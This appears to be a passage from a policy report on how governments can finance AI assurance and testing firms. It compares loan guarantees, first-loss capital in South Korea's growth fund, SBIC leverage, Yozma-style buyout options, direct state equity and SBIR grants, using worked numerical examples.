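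Suppose a bank lends €100m with a guarantee rate of 80% and a cap rate of 25%. The guarantee covers €80m of the lending, and the EIF will pay at most 25% of that, or €20m. If borrowers default on €10m, the EIF pays €8m and the bank loses €2m. If they default on €40m, the EIF pays €20m and the bank loses the other €20m. The bank loses at least a fifth of any bad loan, and it bears all further losses once defaults pass €25m.

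An EU regulation reproduced by Eurlexa sets a maximum guarantee rate of 80%. For a skills and education pilot, the EIF (2020) offered a guarantee rate of up to 80% on finance for students, with a cap rate of up to 25%. The *EGF Guarantees Presentation* (2020) gives a 70% guarantee rate and a cap rate of up to 30% for a pandemic guarantee fund. On €100m of loans, the pilot would pay at most €20m and the pandemic fund at most €21m. The EIF can change the cap rate after assessing the risk of the planned loans, as it told Lithuanian applicants in a *Clarification on the Call for Expression of Interest No. JER-004/6* (2011).

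Results for the EU's loan guarantees look better than those for the WFG and Inbal. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-funded loan guarantee instruments* (2017) found that firms with loans under one of the EU's schemes grew more in assets, sales, wages and productivity. But it also found that many of these firms did not need a guarantee, so some of their borrowing would have happened anyway. Officials do not always test for this. When the InvestEU investment committee approved one guarantee in September 2025, it treated additionality as "deemed to be met" where lenders offer cheaper loans that typically carry higher risk (InvestEU, 2026).

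This is good evidence that caps can limit what the state pays while lenders keep lending. It is weaker evidence about assurance firms, because banks lend mostly to businesses with sales and earn no more than the interest. A cap on the state's payments also cannot help anyone judge whether a testing firm is worth backing.

### South Korea's subordinated public money

South Korea now uses first-loss capital in a programme that includes AI. The Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) set out a plan to supply 150 trillion won (about $113bn) over five years to AI, chips, biotechnology and other industries. The plan assigned 1 trillion won of government money for 2026 to absorb losses first. In *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (April 2026), the commission promised that public money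 would take the first losses on high-risk projects and those that need long-term investors.

One part of the programme sells shares in a fund to ordinary savers. The first offering, in May 2026, combined 600 billion won of senior money from savers with 120 billion won of subordinated money from the state, according to Asia Economy's *National Participation Growth Fund Launches on the 22nd*. The companies managing the fund's ten sub-funds must put in at least 1% themselves, and that money also absorbs losses first. An earlier Korean fund had the same split as the British example, with 80 billion won from the public and 20 billion won from the state, according to Lee, in *Financial Services Commission Sells Second Batch of 80 Billion KRW*.

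The protection is slightly smaller than some coverage suggested. Financial News' *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed* (2026) is accurate only if the 20% refers to the savers' money. The sub-funds are larger than the savers' money alone, so the loss-absorbing layer is about 17.5% of a sub-fund whose managers put in the minimum. If such a sub-fund lost 20% of its value, savers would lose about 3% of their money.

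Savers also receive all of the fund's profits until they have earned 30% over five years, according to Asia Economy's *National Participation Growth Fund to Award Extra Points to Top Managers*. The fund could therefore grow by about 25% before the state earned anything. Managers get 12% of the profit above the 30% benchmark, and more if they invest enough in unlisted or regional companies.

The managers' own stake does little to reduce moral hazard. A company with the minimum stake in an 80 billion won sub-fund can lose 0.8 billion won, but it would earn roughly 1.9 billion won in performance pay if the sub-fund returned 50%. A larger stake would narrow that gap, and companies that offer one get extra points when they apply.

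Savers bought 99.9% of the first offering in four selling days, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea's growth fund sells out in 4 days. Here's why markets care*. Demand was much weaker for a second offering of the same size, which opened on 30 September (Jun, 2026, *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns*). It closed at 86.6% of its target after ten business days, amid a weak stock market, according to the Korean news site Wikitree. Savers may care less about protection of this size than about recent share performance. Nobody can judge the investments yet, because savers cannot withdraw their money for five years.

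The money for AI has gone mainly to chips, data centres and models. In May the programme approved about 800 billion won for FuriosaAI, a chip designer, and none of the approvals that The Korea Herald listed was for an assurance firm. According to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), the regulator plans to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related industries in 2027. Assurance firms could still benefit if the managers chose them.

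### An assurance firm whose customers never appear

First-loss capital is most useful when losses are moderate, but a testing firm that never finds customers may lose everything, because its main asset is the skills of staff who are free to leave.

Suppose such a firm needs £4m. The investors' shares will be worth £20m if it finds customers and nothing if it doesn't. Investors want to double their money on average, so without help they will invest only if they think the chance of finding customers is at least 40%. A guarantee of 75% of losses lowers that threshold to about 29%. If the state instead supplies £0.8m of the £4m as first-loss capital, the threshold stays at 40%. First-loss capital gives private investors a prior claim on whatever is left after a failure, which in this example is nothing.

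A fund that holds many firms would normally avoid this problem, since private investors would have first claim on the money from the successes. But assurance firms waiting for the same regulation may succeed or fail together. If the example fund held only such firms and ended at £10m, first-loss capital would give private investors £10m of their £80m, compared with £8m under pro rata sharing. A 75% guarantee would leave them with £77.5m of their £100m, but it would cost the state £67.5m. A fund that also held firms selling to banks, police forces or AI developers would depend less on a single decision, and first-loss capital would help it more.

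The guarantee is expensive for what it achieves. If a firm has a 30% chance of finding customers, the state expects to pay £2.1m for each £4m firm, mostly to the investors of firms that closed. The same sum would buy 21 audits at £100,000 each, which would give the firm some of the customers it lacks. The guarantee also would not stop investors from waiting for the rules, since in the earlier example of the testing tool, investing now was as attractive as waiting only with full cover.

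One argument for insuring investors against the risk that a government does not make testing compulsory is that they can do little about that decision, so the cover should not make them much more careless. The state could promise a fixed payment, say £3m, if it has not made testing compulsory by a set date. Because the payment would not depend on the size of the loss, investors would keep whatever they recovered by selling the firm's tools or finding other buyers. They would also still bear the cost of poor tests or bad management.

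Such a contract would be hard to write, because a government might introduce a weak requirement that brought in few customers. It would also pay investors whose firms had found enough customers without the requirement. And it would give ministers a financial reason to decide in time, so they could adopt a poor requirement to avoid paying investors.

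## Leveraged funds and state equity

First-loss capital and guarantees reduce private investors' losses when a firm fails. A government can instead increase their gains from success by lending to a fund on fixed terms and letting them keep whatever the fund earns beyond the interest. It can also buy shares in firms on the same terms as other investors, which does not change the balance of risk and reward for investors but lets officials choose the firms.

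### What leverage does to returns

Leverage means adding borrowed money to an investment. In a leveraged fund the public money acts as the loan, and this formula gives the private investors' return:

return on private money = fund return + (public money / private money) × (fund return − cost of public money)

In a leveraged fund, private investors earn the fund's return plus whatever the public money earns after covering its own cost. If a fund has £1 of public money at 4% for each £1 of private money and earns 12% in a year, private investors earn 12% plus 8%, or 20%. If the fund earns only 2%, they earn nothing. With £2 of public money for each £1 of private money, they would earn 28% in the good year and lose 2% in the bad one.

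The formula also works over a fund's whole life if multiples replace yearly returns. The £100m example fund is equally likely to end up worth £50m, £100m or £250m. If half the money is private and half is public, and the fund must repay the public half first with interest of 4% a year for ten years, it owes the state £74m, or 1.48 times what it borrowed. At £250m, private investors get the remaining £176m, a multiple of 3.52. At £100m they get £26m, a multiple of 0.52. At £50m they get nothing, and the state recovers £50m of its £74m.

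Private investors' average multiple is 1.35, hardly better than the 1.33 they would get pro rata. If they always had to repay the loan in full, their average would be 1.19, because the fund earns less on average than the loan costs. They do slightly better than pro rata only because the state writes off £24m one time in three.

Private investors also need the fund to reach £124m to get their £50m back, compared with £100m under pro rata sharing. Below £74m they get none of each extra pound, and above it they keep the whole pound instead of 50p, so they have reason to prefer a few large wins to many small ones.

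Borrowing more magnifies all of these effects. In the table, the fund stays at £100m and only the ratio of public to private money changes. The ratios of 1.25 and 2 are the usual limits in the American programme.

| Public money for each £1 of private money | Owed to the state after ten years | Private multiple at £50m | At £100m | At £250m | Average | Average cost to the state, compared with investing pro rata |
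|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £74m | 0 | 0.52 | 3.52 | 1.35 | £0.7m |
| £1.25 | £82m | 0 | 0.40 | 3.77 | 1.39 | £2.6m |
| £2 | £99m | 0 | 0.04 | 4.54 | 1.53 | £6.4m |

### The American programme

Many countries' leveraged funds copy the Small Business Investment Company (SBIC) programme, which the United States began in 1958. SBICs are privately managed funds licensed by the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency. According to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *SBA's Awarding and Oversight of Small Business Investment Company Licenses* (2026), 336 SBICs held licences in June 2025 and had invested or committed more than $44bn, of which about $25bn was the SBA's share. A year later, Carter (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Associate Administrator Josh Carter* that about 360 funds managed more than $55bn.

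A team that wants a licence first shows the SBA its investment record and its plans. If the SBA approves, the team must raise private money, generally at least $5m, before the fund can borrow. The fund then issues debentures, a kind of bond, and the SBA guarantees repayment of principal and interest, which lets the fund borrow at a little above the government's own rate. The guarantee protects the fund's lenders but not its investors, who lose their money before the SBA loses any. In that respect the arrangement is the reverse of first-loss capital.

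The standard debenture lasts ten years and carries a fixed rate of interest, payable every six months. The SBA usually lets a fund borrow $2 for each $1 of private money. The fund pays 1% when the SBA commits the money, 2% when the fund draws it, and a yearly charge, which Winston & Strawn's *SBA Makes Changes to Annual Charges* (2026) puts at 0.25% from January 2026. The law requires the SBA to set this charge high enough for the programme to cost taxpayers nothing. If the SBA calculates it correctly, the other funds pay for each default.

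Half-yearly interest largely determines which firms a fund can back. A fund that has borrowed $50m at 5% owes $2.5m a year in interest. If it lends to businesses with regular sales, their payments cover the interest. If it owns shares in pre-revenue firms, it may receive no cash until an exit in its seventh or eighth year, and until then it has to pay the interest out of its investors' money. Most managers have chosen lending. In *Small Business Investment Company Investment Diversification and Growth*, the rule that overhauled the programme in 2023, SBA reported that over 75% of the financings by these funds between October 2016 and September 2021 included some debt, and only 18% were long-term equity.

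An assurance firm that already earns steady audit fees could therefore be a good borrower for an SBIC. Suppose a fund borrows two dollars at 5.5% for each dollar of private capital and lends the total to such firms at 11%. If bad loans and running costs take three percentage points, the fund earns 8% before paying its own interest, and its private investors earn 13%. Unlike a venture fund, the lender does not need the firm to grow tenfold or find a buyer. But a firm borrowing $3m on these terms would owe $330,000 a year in interest from the start, which a firm still looking for customers could not pay.

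The SBA tells prospective managers that leverage has added 5 to 10 percentage points to the yearly returns of SBICs that rank in the top half of private equity funds. With two dollars borrowed for each private dollar, that implies these funds' investments earned 2.5 to 5 points a year more than their loans cost, which is plausible. But leverage helps good funds most, so the figure is a poor guide to what an average investor should expect.

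### The losses on participating securities

The SBA has tried before to support funds that buy shares. Between 1994 and 2004 it offered participating securities, under which it paid a fund's interest and the fund repaid the SBA only out of profits. In return the SBA got a share of those profits, typically less than 10%. More than half of the funds made no profit, and the SBA got back less than half of the $2.8bn it advanced in this way.

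The SBA blames several features of the design. Funds could distribute profits early and make their losses later. Suppose a fund sold its best company for a £40m profit, paid £36m to private investors and £4m to the state, and its other companies then failed. Unless the contract made the investors return the money, the state could end up as the only party with a loss, and the SBA found several cases like this. Calculating each payout was also complicated and took both sides a great deal of work.

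The funds had also invested in similar companies. Before 2001, about half of their financings went to computing, information technology and related services, and almost half went to companies less than two years old. The portfolio lost value when technology shares collapsed. By May 2004, programme officials expected a total cost of almost $2bn on an outstanding portfolio of $5bn, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *The SBIC Program* (2004).

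The effect of the contract is hard to separate from the effect of the crash, since private venture funds of the same years also did badly. Still, a fund of assurance firms would share the traits that hurt these funds. Its companies would be young and concentrated in one part of one industry, and several might depend on the same decision by a regulator.

An instrument can also fail because few funds want it. The SBA offered a "discount" debenture, with no interest to pay for five years, for investments in poorer areas and in energy saving. It accounted for less than 0.5% of the borrowing since 2000, and no fund ever used it for energy saving. The SBA thinks managers disliked the steep discount, which gave them much less than they would have to repay, and having to pay interest from year five, when few of their companies were ready for sale.

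### Accrual loans and critical technology

Since August 2023, the SBA has offered accrual debentures. Interest builds up over ten years, and the fund has nothing to pay until the end unless it distributes money to its investors earlier. In that case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accrual and Reinvestor Small Business Investment Companies (SBICs)* (2023), the fund first pays all the charges and interest it owes, then repays at least a proportionate part of the loan, and private investors get the rest.

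A fund with $40m of private money can borrow at most $50m through accrual debentures under the 1.25 limit. If it borrows the full amount and sells its first company for $30m when it owes $5m in interest, it must pay the $5m and then use at least five-ninths of the remaining $25m, or $13.9m, to reduce the loan. At most $11.1m goes to the investors. This prevents private investors from taking early profits while the state waits to be repaid, as they could with participating securities.

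The loans are still risky. The SBA estimated that 36% of the money lent through accrual debentures in the 2024 financial year would eventually default, compared with 17% for standard ones. It expected to recover 68% and 80% of those sums respectively. The expected loss is therefore about 11.5 cents per dollar of accrual lending and 3.4 cents per dollar of standard lending. At that year's annual charge of 0.129%, ten years of charges plus the up-front fees would bring in about 4.3 cents per dollar. That roughly covers the expected losses on standard loans but not on accrual loans, so funds that lend to established businesses would in effect have subsidised funds that buy shares in new ones. Since January 2026, the SBA has charged accrual borrowers a higher rate.

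The inspector general found almost no defaults in the programme over the past five years. This is reassuring about standard loans, but accrual loans have existed for little more than three years and can run for ten before the fund must repay anything. The inspector general also checked only four approved licences, one pending application and three examination reports.

A version for defence-related technology uses the same loans. In September 2023, the Department of Defense and the SBA began taking applications for funds that commit at least 60% of the capital they invest to a list of critical technologies. The list includes "trusted AI and autonomy" (Office of Strategic Capital, 2025). The first 13 funds could each borrow up to $175m, according to Federal News Network's *DoD, SBA to pour over $2.8 billion into small businesses*.

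The Department of Defense's *Investment Policy Statement* (2025) asks applicants to explain why their chosen areas are short of investment, which is a sensible test of additionality. It also counts money towards the 60% target even if the company that received it later fails, so the target gives managers no reason to avoid risky firms. But nothing in the rule favours assurance, so a fund could meet the target by investing in chips and spacecraft without ever backing a testing firm.

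A specialist assurance fund might do better to take money from a fund that borrows than to borrow itself. The SBA also licenses "reinvestor" funds, which put at least half their money into other funds and can borrow $2 for each private dollar. Reinvestors must serve an underfunded field, and the Department of Defense treats a focus on critical technology as automatically meeting that requirement. An assurance fund too small to seek its own licence could take money from a reinvestor, although its investors would then pay two sets of managers.

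### The American limits since May 2026

Congress has raised the borrowing limits repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *SBA Small Business Investment Company Program* (2018) traces earlier increases, including one that lifted the limit for a single fund from $150m to $175m, and notes that some critics feared larger federal losses. The latest increase came with the Investing in All of America Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Investing in All of America Act Expands SBIC Leverage* (2026) gives the new limit as $250m for a fund that pays interest at least twice a year, while the limit for accrual and reinvestor funds remains $175m. The Act also reduced the maximum ratio of public to private money from 3:1 to 2:1, but the dollar limit had usually stopped funds before they reached the old ratio.

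Funds can borrow beyond these limits if they invest in rural or low-income areas, small manufacturers or critical technology. Each dollar invested in a qualifying firm adds a dollar to the limit, up to half of the fund's private capital or $125m, whichever is lower. Only investments made after the Act became law count. CohnReznick's *SBIC updates* (2026) reports that loans now qualify in addition to shares.

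Carter told Congress that many funds could gain nearly $200m of extra capacity. That figure adds the $75m increase in the borrowing limit to the full $125m bonus, so a fund needs at least $250m of private capital to get all of it. The average SBIC manages only about $150m, including what it borrows.

The bonus does not help a small fund, because it raises the dollar limit on borrowing without changing the ratio of borrowing to private capital. An accrual fund that may borrow $1.25 for each private dollar must raise $140m to borrow $175m. That $140m is almost as much as the total raised by the six assurance firms whose funding rounds appear in the earlier table. A fund with $40m to invest in such firms can borrow $50m, as it could before the Act.

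A testing firm might not earn the bonus, either. The *Investing in All of America Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) requires a technology firm to operate mainly in one of the "covered" technology categories defined in defence law. The Office of Strategic Capital lists 33 covered areas separately from its 14 critical ones. A firm might therefore count towards a fund's 60% commitment without earning the fund any extra borrowing.

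The SBA gave funds and applicants until 1 September 2026 to ask for the higher standard limit. Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) reports that they had to submit a ten-year repayment forecast. Funds could not use the extra borrowing to increase their management fees retroactively. Fees can depend on how much a fund is expected to borrow, so without this rule managers could have gained from a bigger loan even if their investors did not.

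### Britain's Enterprise Capital Funds

Britain adapted the American model in the mid-2000s to create Enterprise Capital Funds, which buy shares. Jääskeläinen, Maula and Murray (2007), in *Profit distribution and compensation structures*, class these funds as a loan structure and describe the scheme as a local interpretation of the SBIC. Private managers compete for public money, which can make up as much as two-thirds of a fund, and raise the rest privately. As first planned, a fund could invest up to £2m in each company, about what a young testing firm might need.

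When a fund sells its companies, it first pays the state a modest fixed return on its money. Private investors then receive more of the remaining profit than they would under pro rata sharing. Because the state waits until these sales for its return, the fund can hold pre-revenue firms without paying interest every six months.

Contracts of this type can also give the state a small share of the later profits. Suppose the example fund first pays the state its £24m of interest, then returns capital equally to both sides, and finally splits any further profit 80:20 in favour of the private investors. The private investors' multiples are then 0.26, 0.76 and 3.02, averaging 1.35. The average is the same as when the state gets all its money back first, but private investors lose less in the bad cases and gain less in the good one. The state can therefore choose how much private investors' returns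 vary without paying more on average.

British evidence on how well these funds work is mixed. Baldock and North, in *The role of UK government hybrid venture capital funds*, observe that government support helped stimulate virtually all of the world's flourishing venture capital markets. But governments also supported markets that did not flourish, as Germany did with the WFG, so this is weak evidence for any particular instrument. Small fund sizes, and limits on where and how much the funds may invest, have lowered the returns of British schemes that mix public and private money. A fund restricted to assurance firms would have the same problems, since its managers would have few companies to choose from and little money to support the best ones in later rounds.

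### Yozma's option to buy out the state

Israel's Yozma programme, which began in 1993, gave private investors a different way to gain from success by letting them buy the state's share of their fund at cost plus interest within five years. The state put about $8m into each of ten private funds, around 40% of the money, and shared losses pro rata. By most accounts, the private investors in eight of the ten funds bought the state out.

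This reverses the WFG's buy-back clause. In Yozma the investors held the cheap option, and it limited the state's gains instead of theirs.

Suppose the example fund has £50m from each side and private investors can buy the state's half for £74m, the same sum the fund would owe on the loan. If the fund is worth £50m or £100m, they do not use the option and share the result pro rata. At £250m, they pay £74m for a stake worth £125m, and their multiple is 3.52.

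| Terms, with £50m private and £50m public | Private multiple at £50m | At £100m | At £250m | Average | Average cost to the state, compared with investing pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.33 | None |
| Loan, repaid first | 0 | 0.52 | 3.52 | 1.35 | £0.7m |
| Interest first, then capital equally, then profit 80:20 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 3.02 | 1.35 | £0.6m |
| Option to buy the state's share | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.52 | 1.67 | £17.0m |

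The option is by far the most generous of these terms. It gives private investors the best result from the loan and spares them its worst ones, at the state's expense. In the same fund, guaranteeing 75% of the private investors' losses would cost the state only about £6.3m on average.

The option to buy out the state has an advantage over a guarantee because it is worth most to investors who choose well. Jääskeläinen and colleagues add that an early buyout is a public sign of success and lets the government reinvest the money without waiting for the fund to close.

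Private investors usually know more than officials about how the companies are doing, so those with an option to buy the state's share could use it shortly before announcing a profitable sale. A shorter exercise period would limit this, as would a clause giving the state part of the profit from any sale in the year after the buyout.

The option alone is also unlikely to explain Yozma's success. Its funds had to bring in experienced foreign partners, and they invested at the start of a long boom in technology shares. If a state offered the same terms to a weak manager in a small market, the main effect would be that the state gave up its share of any gains.

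### How much these terms can achieve

Jääskeläinen and colleagues simulated 250 early-stage funds to compare such terms without the effects of each country's history. Each fund lasted ten years and made up to 15 investments over its first four years. A company could receive up to three rounds of money, two years apart, and after each round its value changed by one of four multiples chosen at random. The managers stopped funding any company that was not expected to return at least the money put in.

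The state and the private investors each supplied 49.5% of the money, and the managers 1%. The managers charged a yearly fee of 2.5% and took 20% of the profits once investors had earned 5% a year. Private investors wanted 9.5% a year after these costs, the long-run average for European private equity. If everyone invested pro rata, the companies had to earn 11.3% a year before costs to provide that return. The paper then examined how far the companies' return could fall, under different terms, before private investors got less than 9.5%.

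| Terms | Return the companies must earn for private investors to get 9.5% |
|---|---|
| Pro rata | 11.3% |
| State lends its half at 5% a year | 9.4% |
| State's profit capped at 5% a year | 8.7% |
| State guarantees 75% of losses | 11.3% |
| State's money goes in first, private money later | 2.9% |

The loan and the cap made little difference. Even if the state charged no interest, the companies would still have to earn 7.4% under the loan and 6.5% under the cap. Both work by passing on the state's surplus, so they have the least effect when that surplus is small. They work best where, in the paper's words, the need for them is "less pressing".

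Investing the state's money first looks far more powerful, partly because private investors earn their return over a shorter period. If they earn a multiple of 1.33 on money that stays in a fund for six years, their return is 4.9% a year. If the state funds the first three years and private investors join for the last three, the same multiple gives them about 10% a year, but the same profit in pounds. They are better off only if they can use their money profitably during the first three years. The shorter period also makes losses look worse when expressed as an annual rate.

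The guarantee had no effect in the simulation, although a similar guarantee raised investors' average multiple from 1.33 to 1.46 in the example fund. The results differ because the funds face different risks of loss. The simulation result is for the typical fund, which spreads its money over 15 companies that succeed or fail independently, and which rarely loses money overall when it expects a positive return. The example fund has a one-in-three chance of losing half its money. A fund of assurance firms all waiting for the same rule would be more like the example fund.

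Low returns also make it hard to attract managers, who would earn little carried interest. Removing the requirement that investors earn 5% first helped only slightly. Raising the managers' share of profits helped more, but when the companies earned only 3.1% a year, the managers needed all the profit to match what they could earn elsewhere. The authors doubt that investors would agree to give managers more than about 30%. Unless the state solves this problem, it may attract mainly inexperienced managers with few alternatives.

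In the model, special terms could make up for a shortfall in expected returns of at most five to nine percentage points for investors and managers combined. The nine-point figure required the state to invest first. These are best cases, since the model assumes that managers work just as hard when they expect to earn nothing. It also assumes that the terms do not affect which managers apply, but this biases the figures downward, because generous rewards for success might attract better managers.

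The example fund's average multiple of 1.33 over ten years is a return of about 2.9% a year before costs. In the simulation, private investors would accept a return that low only if the state's money went in first, and managers would still earn less than they could elsewhere. If assurance firms can offer only that return, lending to their investors will not be enough, and the government would do more good by raising the firms' sales. If the firms can offer 9% or 10%, a leveraged fund could be enough to attract private investment.

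### Buying shares directly

When a government buys the same class of share as other investors, the private investors' multiples do not change. Jääskeläinen and colleagues argue that investing on equal terms does little to change the prospects that kept investors away. The government's money mainly makes the round larger, which can keep a firm going for longer.

Britain's £500m Sovereign AI fund takes stakes of £1m to £10m. A £1m stake in a testing firm valued at £4m before the investment would give the state 20% of the firm and might pay for ten staff for a year. The amount available for shares may be well below £500m, because the UK government also described a separate £282m offer of research support for start-ups when it launched the fund. If that money comes out of the £500m, at most £218m is left, enough for about 20 to 200 stakes.

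Private investors and other public bodies also put money into some of the same companies. The British Business Bank joined the investment in the chip designer Fractile, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund backed Agon. An investment at Sovereign AI's usual maximum would be under a fifth of Agon's $70m round. When several public bodies invest together, the size of a round is a less reliable sign of what private investors think of the company.

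The fund can also ask for a right of first refusal, sometimes in exchange for computing time rather than cash. In April 2026 the government gave six start-ups time on national supercomputers and agreed such rights with several of them. A start-up gives up no shares at that point, and the public gets a cheap way to share in success that public computers helped produce.

However, the right can make it harder for the company to raise money. Suppose an outside investor spends three months examining a testing firm and offers £5m for a fifth of it. If the state can step in ahead of that investor, it will tend to do so only when the price is a bargain. An investor who expects this will offer less, or not examine the firm at all. The damage would be small if the right covered only part of each round. The government did not state the right's scope when it announced the first agreements, and it did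 not publish the size of its stake in Callosum.

None of the companies the fund has publicly taken a stake in is mainly an assurance firm. Among the six that received computing time, Doubleword comes closest. It helps businesses run AI models and offers tools that let regulated users audit those models on their own systems. Cosine, which builds coding agents for defence and other regulated work, advertises assurance as a feature of its own product. Neither firm mainly assesses systems that other companies built.

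The absence may reflect timing, as the fund is less than eight months old and was already talking to about 30 firms about computing time when it launched. It may also reflect the fund's demand for huge commercial potential.

Direct equity has one advantage over leverage for a government that wants more assurance. Private managers choose the companies in a leveraged fund, and better terms raise the reward for whatever they already prefer, whereas Sovereign AI's managers can choose to buy a stake in a testing firm. However, Jääskeläinen and colleagues describe government attempts to pick winning firms as largely discredited, and warn that direct stakes can displace private money. Sovereign AI tries to avoid the problem of government picking winners by putting a venture capitalist in charge, but a venture capitalist may pass over the same testing firms that private funds do.

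## Grants and public laboratories for firms without revenue

A testing firm needs money before it has anything to sell, and it has few other sources of funding if venture funds turn it down. A government can give the firm a grant or pay a public laboratory to do work that many such firms can use. The evidence for small grants is fairly strong, but Britain has put almost all of its dedicated assurance money into a laboratory.

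### Why a firm without revenue cannot borrow

Banks rarely lend to innovative new businesses because these businesses typically lack collateral and revenue, according to ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank. An assurance firm's main assets are its software and the skills of its staff, and a bank could recover little from either if the firm closed.

Suppose a firm without revenue spends £50,000 a month and borrows £250,000 at 10% a year, to be repaid monthly over three years. The repayments add about £8,000 a month to its costs, so the money runs out in a little over four months, when the firm still owes about £226,000. If the firm has an even chance of closing with nothing left, then to break even on average the bank would have to collect £500,000 from it if it survives.

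### What a grant does for the firm

A £250,000 grant pays for five months of the same firm's costs, and the founders give up no shares. If they raised the £250,000 from investors who valued the firm at £2m before the investment, they would give up 11% of it. If the firm later sold for £20m, that 11% would be worth £2.2m.

A grant also changes the terms of the next funding round. Suppose that after five months the firm's tests work well enough for investors to value it at £4m, and it raises £1m. Founders who started with a grant would still own 80% of the firm, while founders who sold shares at the start would own 71%. Without those five months of work, the firm might not have raised the money.

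Applying for a grant also takes staff time. American founders and investors told the economist Sabrina Howell that an application could occupy one or two employees full time for two months, which would cost £14,000 to £28,000 at £7,000 a month each. In the American competitions that Howell studied, about one applicant in six or seven won. At those odds, a £250,000 grant has an expected value of roughly £39,000, which leaves an expected gain of about £11,000 to £25,000 after the cost of applying. A firm with two employees might have to stop looking for customers while it wrote the application.

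Many grants cover only part of a project. *AI Champions* (2026), a competition run by the British innovation agency Innovate UK, offered small companies up to 70% of the cost of feasibility studies costing £150,000 to £250,000, so the largest possible grant was £175,000. For a firm that normally spends £50,000 a month and would have done the work anyway, that grant covers three and a half months of spending. If the firm takes on extra work to qualify, it has to find the remaining £75,000 itself and runs out of money a month and a half sooner.

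### Winners and near misses in the United States

The best evidence on such grants comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which 11 American agencies fund research in small firms. Firms first compete for a small award, and winners can then apply for a larger one. The limits are now $305,000 and $2m (Cohen et al., 2026), up from about $150,000 and $1m at the end of the period that *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) examined. The government takes no shares and asks for no matching money.

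Howell used records of energy competitions at the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then decided that number. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be much alike, and any later gap between them is probably due to the award. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), the working version of the paper, reports that firms on either side of the cutoff had similar ages, patents and earlier funding.

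In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), Howell later matched many of the same firms to census records of their staff and sales. The table combines the results.

| Outcome | First award, about $150,000 | Second award, about $1m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | Rose from 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
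| Chance of ever having revenue | Rose from 52% to 63% | No measurable effect |
| Revenue | 15% higher | No significant effect |
| Employees | 19% more | No significant effect |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | Large increase, of uncertain size | Smaller increase |

The patent estimates vary widely. Howell's 2019 report puts the increase in patents from a first award at about 250%, while the National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*, a review for the department, gives the published 2017 figure as at least 30%. The review also describes a doubling in the likelihood of revenue, a much bigger effect than in the 2014 version. The estimates for venture capital are consistent across all the versions, and more than two-thirds of that effect appeared within two years.

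These figures are a rare direct measure of additionality. A hundred first awards cost $15m, and 19 of the winners go on to raise venture capital. About ten would have raised it anyway, so the programme spends roughly $1.7m for each additional firm that raises venture capital.

Young firms gained the most. The award raised the chance of receiving venture capital by 16.8 percentage points for firms less than three years old and by 4.7 points for firms aged ten or more. It also helped more when venture capital was scarce.

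### Why the first award worked

A sensible investor would have learned little about a firm from officials' decision to give it an award. Howell used the officials' rankings, which investors never saw, and found that highly ranked winners did no better later than winners who only just qualified. Extra cash does not explain the award's effect either, because the second award provided far more cash but had a much smaller effect.

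Howell concludes that the money mattered because firms used it to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power won a first award in May 2011 to test a device that generates electricity from ocean waves. That November it raised $1.6m from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the testing.

An assurance firm could use a grant in the same way, by running its tests on a real system and checking whether they predict later failures. This should persuade an investor who doubts the method. It might not persuade one who doubts that anybody will pay for assurance, which is the more common worry. But many of Howell's firms faced a similar problem, because they sold clean energy in a country with no carbon price, and their market also depended on rules the government had not made. The first award still made revenue more likely.

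### Why the second award did not

The weak results for the second award may reflect who applied for it, since the firms doing best often had no use for the money or were not eligible. Almost 40% of first-award winners never applied, and those that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research, published by NBER. The rules required firms to keep to their original business strategy and excluded those more than half owned by investors.

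Howell had too few second-stage applicants to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, so she compared all the winners with all the losers. That method should overstate the award's effect, since officials presumably chose the better firms, but she still found no significant effect on growth. She recommends more one-off grants to small, young firms instead of a smaller number of large grants that fund a firm through several stages (NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*). A larger grant that allowed firms to change their plans and take on investors might do better, but this study does not show whether it would.

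Some companies also become specialists in winning grants. Seven firms in Howell's data each applied more than 50 times. Each earlier award reduced the effect of a firm's next award on its patents by 20%. A funder of assurance firms could limit this by giving each firm only one grant, or by giving priority to firms that had never won.

### Earlier and later studies

Josh Lerner's 1999 study compared firms that won SBIR awards between 1983 and 1985 with similar firms that did not. According to Howell's summary in slides for the National Academies, the winners grew more, but only if they had no earlier awards and were in regions with plenty of venture capital. This gives governments reason to doubt that grants can make up for a lack of private investors.

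Lerner's method could not rule out that officials had picked firms that would have grown anyway. Scott Wallsten raised this objection and studied 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants from the early 1990s. He found no effect on employment, and estimated that each grant dollar replaced a dollar the firm would have spent on research itself.

Howell's work suggests how both could be right. She found that awards seem to add to private investment among small, new firms but displace it among larger firms that win many awards. A programme's average effect would then depend on which kind of firm it mostly funds.

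The closest thing to a replication is *The causal effects of R&D grants*, which compares firms on either side of the award line for the SME Instrument, a programme the EU modelled on the American one. Grants increased investment, employment, survival and the chance of later private equity finance, and younger and smaller firms gained most. The estimates for revenue were positive but imprecise.

Researchers disagree about whether investors treat a grant as a mark of quality. In *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, Levratto and Quignon (2021) found that European firms with proof-of-concept grants obtained more credit, and took this as evidence that the grant reassured lenders. But they compared winners with similar-looking firms, so the winners may have been better in ways the data did not capture. Santoleri et al. think the two explanations are hard to separate and note that nobody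 has direct causal evidence of a quality signal.

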